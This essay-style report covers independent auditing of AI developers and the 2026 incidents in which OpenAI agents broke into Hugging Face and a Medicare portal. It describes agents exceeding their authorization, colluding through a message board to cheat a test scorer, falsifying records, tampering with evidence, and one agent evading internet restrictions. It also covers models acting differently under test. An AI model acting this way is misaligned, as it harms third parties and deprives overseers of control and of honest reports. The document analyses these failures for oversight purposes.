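This suggests that an outsider who can send a hiring system enough applications can check it for unequal treatment with little help from its developer. She needs much more help when the system's answers may be dishonest. However, deeper access did not always improve the lie detectors' performance on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data.

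Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so auditors try to make their tests resemble real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to distinguish transcripts of automated audits from real ones. When they gave the auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the average score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate of the misbehaviour they were looking for did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had not obviously misled them. Outside auditors would usually have to get real prompts, tool definitions and codebases from the developer or deployer.

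Developers can also test their own audits. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an automated agent identified the three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, and Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

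### Who decides what an evaluator sees

Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and researchers who probe a model may lose access or face legal threats. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and Casper (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which makes them more likely to miss dangers. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They propose three levels of access, from querying a model with minimal information about it to inspecting its internals with comprehensive information.

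*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes deep, secure access to non-public information in its definition of an audit. Developers have reasons not to publish this information. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Letting a few outsiders examine it and publish their conclusions is a reasonable compromise, though everyone else then depends on them.

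Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text they produce before answering. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers still have to take METR's word for this, but METR did not develop the models.

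Others have seen much less. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days to investigate. The table below gives the limits on their work, as listed by Goyal and colleagues, and the terms of three later arrangements, made after Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to admit outside evaluators. The terms come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (relaying a TechCrunch report), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

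| Arrangement | People and time | What it covers | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Three researchers, six days | Seven questions agreed beforehand | No queries to the main model involved; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Anthropic's models, safety practices and handling of risk, with tools similar to those of its own risk teams | Anthropic can ask METR to leave out narrow categories, such as customer data |
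| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their developer's controls, using selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only those tests |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the NPR report, republished by Boise State Public Radio, that none of OpenAI's evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more of its staff, and that no standards for such arrangements existed yet. The earlier cases support her criticism. Cruise employees could read in a chat channel that the car had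 moved after the impact, and Boeing staff knew about the slow response in the simulator. An evaluator who saw only the files relevant to an agreed question would probably have missed both.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable even when access is poor, because readers who know what the evaluator did not see can give its conclusions less weight.

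An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the developer. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It has appointed the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

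A rival developer has less reason to be lenient. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some outside safeguards switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). A rival has the necessary expertise, but it may also gain from making a competitor look bad. This check also needed the consent of the company being tested.

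### What outsiders can establish on their own

Outsiders can measure how a system behaves in ordinary use without the developer's cooperation. For example, independent doctors could check a random sample of a system's prescription renewals. But a hidden aim may affect a system's behaviour only rarely. If the system favoured a paying drug company in 1 renewal out of 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no such case about 74 percent of the time.

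Outsiders can also prove that a fault exists, because one example that others can reproduce is enough. They can't prove that a model has no hidden aim, even with the developer's full cooperation, since good methods still miss some. Cooperation does give them a better chance of finding a hidden aim if there is one, and it lets them know whether the model they tested is the one in use.

Publishing a model's weights solves part of this problem. Anyone can test the model for as long as they like and examine its internals, and the developer can't withdraw access from a critic. Sheshadri and colleagues built their test models on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, whose weights are public, and released the results so that others could repeat the work. Auditors can also publish a hash of the file they examined, as Wheeler proposed for binaries. A clinic that ran its own copy could check it against the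 hash, so its patients would have to take the developer's word that the audited version was in use only if the developer hosted the model instead.

Outsiders also learn nothing from published weights about versions that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise in internal use, often long before release. Developers also often publish weights without the training data, which was among the most useful evidence in the Marks game. An auditor with only the weights can search for a hidden aim without the developer's permission, but she may lack the best clues to where it came from.

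## OpenAI's agents in 2026: actions that nobody had authorized

In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents broke into two organisations' systems while the company was training and testing them. The agents ran mostly on unreleased models. In June, an agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, several hundred agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

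OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, came out the same day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline of the Medicare breach, based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November.

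| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What OpenAI had authorized | Attacking test targets inside an isolated environment | Researching public spending on medicines |
| Who had not agreed to it | Hugging Face, and people whose login details the agents used | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| Date of the intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
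| When the affected organisation knew of the intrusion | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, when it read an email OpenAI had sent the day before |
| When the public knew | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Late September, from the prime minister |

### Permission to attack a test target

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Wijk and colleagues report that each agent was instructed to use one specified flaw in its target and told that any other approach would fail.

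ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw alone. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

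Some agents were acting on requests from other agents, which they may have taken as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some cases. This may help explain what they did, but it gave them no additional permission, because no agent had any authority over Hugging Face to pass on.

OpenAI had no such authority either. It could let its software attack its own test machines, but only Hugging Face could let anyone into Hugging Face's systems, so the attack would have been unauthorized even if OpenAI had ordered it. Nor did the agents have permission to use the login details they found exposed on the internet just because someone had been careless with them. The agents also took four private collections of code from Hugging Face, used a customer's account at an unnamed storage service, and took control of a program run by a customer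 of Modal, a cloud company.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

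Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen login details, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after (OpenAI, 2026).

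### A question about skin medicines

The June agent's task was much more ordinary. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on skin disease medicines in communities in Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

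The portal let anyone look up published statistics. That permission did not cover reading the server's internal files or saving a test file there, and the research task could not authorize either action. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records, personal information or credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent consulted.

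The news took 92 days to travel from the breach to the prime minister's office:

| Stage | Days |
| --- | --- |
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 54, at most |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 29, at least |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email. The government therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the delay.

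Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds a second reason, that staff saw the problem as technical and wanted to deal with technical counterparts. Kwon accepted that neither reason was good enough.

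OpenAI knew about the flaw in the government portal for at least four weeks before the agency that could fix it did. The flaw was still there on 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed it. Waiting for facts might justify a delay of a few days, since a false alarm wastes people's time, but not four weeks. OpenAI had reported another flaw quickly in July, when it told the supplier of its shared internal service about it the day after finding out how badly agents had compromised the service.

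At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. These organisations, like the pedestrian the Cruise car dragged, had no chance to refuse what the system did.

### Where the failures lay

The agents went beyond what OpenAI had allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, whereas *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that the July system kept pursuing its objective after its containment had failed. DeBardeleben is right that the agents were still trying to pass the test, but an authorization covers means as well as ends, and the instructions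 had specified the means. A builder hired to extend a kitchen exceeds his permission if he takes bricks from the neighbour's wall, even though he is still working on the kitchen.

OpenAI, the developer, failed to contain its agents in July and failed to give adequate notice of the Medicare breach. Better notification would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, and Services Australia would have needed it even if nobody could have foreseen the breach.

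The company had also been slow to disclose another incident. Its agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI then promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

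No public authority had approved either exercise. California could suspend Cruise's permits, but nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable permit to withdraw, so only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it had failed to notice what they were doing. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that disclosure was also up to the company.

The Medicare breach may not have been illegal. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore does not show that the breach was lawful.

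### What this does to permissions that users have already given

Suppose a woman has authorized a ChatGPT agent to search the web and manage her email. The incidents affect her reasons for keeping that permission, but they do not cancel it, because she gave it for different tasks.

OpenAI argues that its products have protections that the test agents lacked. It reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production set-up. It also ran its products' automatic review system on some of the July agents' records and found that the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. Both results are relevant, but OpenAI produced them itself. The first is also only a ratio, so users can't learn from it how often the behaviour still occurs. If half the agents misbehaved in the test, for example, a hundredfold drop would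 leave 1 in 200.

Most of the July agents ran on a research prototype. This is only partly reassuring, because Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers were already using, though the agents ran it without its usual filters against hacking.

The Medicare breach should worry this user more than the larger attack does, because hardly any customers ask an agent to break into software, but many ask for figures that are hard to find. Nobody had told the June agent to hack anything. It overstepped when the information proved difficult to get. It also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so the user can be reassured only if those safeguards work, and she mainly has OpenAI's word that they do.

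A user's permission cannot cover what her agent does to other people. If the agent opened someone else's private file while answering her question, the file's owner would still have grounds to complain. She therefore needs someone to notice when the agent oversteps and tell her.

The incidents also reduce what she can infer from OpenAI's silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that she puts the chance of a serious incident in any three months at 10 percent. If OpenAI promptly disclosed 90 percent of incidents, three months of silence would lower her estimate to about 1 percent. If it disclosed only 30 percent, the same silence would lower her estimate only to about 7 percent.

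OpenAI also said nothing about Medicare while people were deciding what to let its agents do. By the test applied to Cruise's passengers, this silence undermines a user's consent only if OpenAI owed her the information and she would have refused had she known. OpenAI's duty to tell Services Australia is clearer than any duty to tell every user.

She can give the agent some permissions and withhold others. DeBardeleben proposes requiring a stronger case for trusting an agent the more it can change and the harder its actions are to undo. On that basis, she might let the agent keep drafting emails but not let it send them or have her passwords.

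### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

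A pause is better evidence than a promise, because the company gives something up and the danger is removed while the pause lasts. But OpenAI decides when its pause ends, so the pause is not an independent check. The company said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Its judgment had been wrong on 7 July, when testing resumed two days after staff discovered the agents' administrator access.

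Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies affected parties even before it fully understands an incident. It had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Outsiders can check faster notification more easily than a claim about safeguards, because whoever receives a warning knows when it came. They still cannot count the incidents that OpenAI misses or does not report.

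OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* notes that the delay came days after the Australian breaches became public.

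Giving up a release suggests that OpenAI took its test results seriously, and it protects customers from that model. It does less to protect organisations such as Services Australia, because a model can reach other people's systems before the company decides whether to release it. Both breaches happened while OpenAI was training or testing models internally. OpenAI also ran the tests behind the decision itself, so this was another dependent check.

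### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as the first of three steps, and Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

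Of these measures, embedded evaluators have the best chance of providing an independent check, if they get the access discussed in the previous section. The pledge is still a promise by the developer, which also negotiates the terms. An evaluator who had seen the security team's record on 12 August could have shortened the wait for Services Australia, but only if the terms allowed her to tell the agency herself or to make OpenAI do so.

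The review of the Hugging Face attack shows how the terms of a careful outside review can leave a gap. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that it asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The Medicare breach fell outside both periods. The scope also excluded whether the agents' behaviour was part of a broader pattern. When the review appeared on 26 August, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, but readers of the review did not learn of it. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the dates to hide the breach, since the parties agreed on the scope in July, before OpenAI is first known to have documented it.

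The White House accord of 29 September commits its signatories to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

The external auditor could add an independent check, but how much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and whether anyone publishes the findings. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could leave. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but an overseer without legal powers could do little more than criticise a company that left. For now the accord is mostly another set of promises, though breaking them would be somewhat more embarrassing because six companies made them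 publicly and together.

### Promises that their maker may revise

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new version of the policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the motive in its title.

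A reasonable argument supports the change. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous systems slightly later and from less careful developers. A company writing rules for a fast-moving technology will also make mistakes, and sticking to a bad rule protects nobody. Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is much better than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it.

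Even so, the exception removes much of the pledge's value. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company most, which is when competitors are close behind. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without much harm, even if it has made no pledge.

Trusting a promise that its maker may revise therefore partly means predicting that the maker will keep wanting to honor it. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance each year of withdrawing a pledge. The pledge then has about an even chance of lasting three years. If the company is most likely to withdraw the pledge when somebody needs it, the chance that it will hold at that moment is lower still.

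Revisable promises still have some value because they let outsiders see when a company changes course. A company that announces a revision in advance also gives people time to reconsider. Someone who had allowed an Anthropic system to act only because of the pledge no longer has that reason and should reconsider. If she had made the pledge a condition of her permission, the permission has lapsed. For most users, who never heard of the pledge, the only change in February was in how much protection they had.

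A company may also pause without having promised to. In August 2026, after incidents with its own agents, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause is some evidence that Anthropic still takes such risks seriously, but it does not show what the company would do if a pause of many months threatened its position.

### When penalties fall on people and not on the system

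Legal penalties could replace some of these promises. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubts that penalties can do for AI systems what they do for people. When an institution gives a person authority, she knows she could lose her job, professional standing or liberty for misusing it, and this affects her decisions. An AI system has no career to protect, and retraining it or shutting it down alters software without threatening anyone's future. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the system, a mismatch he calls accountability asymmetry.

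He considers the objection that holding companies liable is enough, since nobody punishes autopilots or medical devices. He agrees that companies should be responsible, but answers that liability determines who pays after a failure, and something still has to stop the harmful action beforehand. He recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only approver and auditor.

The July incident supports the deterrence argument less than one might expect. People whose careers were at stake could have stopped the test in June, but they let it run. As far as OpenAI's report shows, they misjudged what they were seeing, an error that fear of punishment doesn't correct.

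The agents did respond to something like a penalty. They believed the scorer would disqualify them if it saw how they had cheated. In at least 20 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents showed interest in tampering with the evidence of what they had done, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications. DeBardeleben warns that a system that cares about sanctions may learn to conceal its faults, and the agents' behavior looks like a mild case of this. Giving AI systems more to lose could therefore make them harder to oversee.

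His remedy does not depend on the argument about deterrence, because a separate approver could have blocked the agents' access to the internet whether or not they feared anything. But the approver has to actually be separate from the agents. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

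Penalties on companies can also work earlier than DeBardeleben's answer suggests. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the Medicare breach. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Such a law would still punish developers after the event, but it would give them a reason to fix containment beforehand.

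The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Unlike the pledges and the accord, these duties would still bind a company that changed its mind. Companies that report on time could expect some protection from penalties, so they would be less tempted to stay silent while gathering facts. OpenAI had said at the October hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

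None of this was law by December, but the government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Australia may find it hard to enforce the rules when a foreign company runs tests abroad. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to assess the models. The agencies that receive the reports will need staff too, since OpenAI's email about Medicare sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day.
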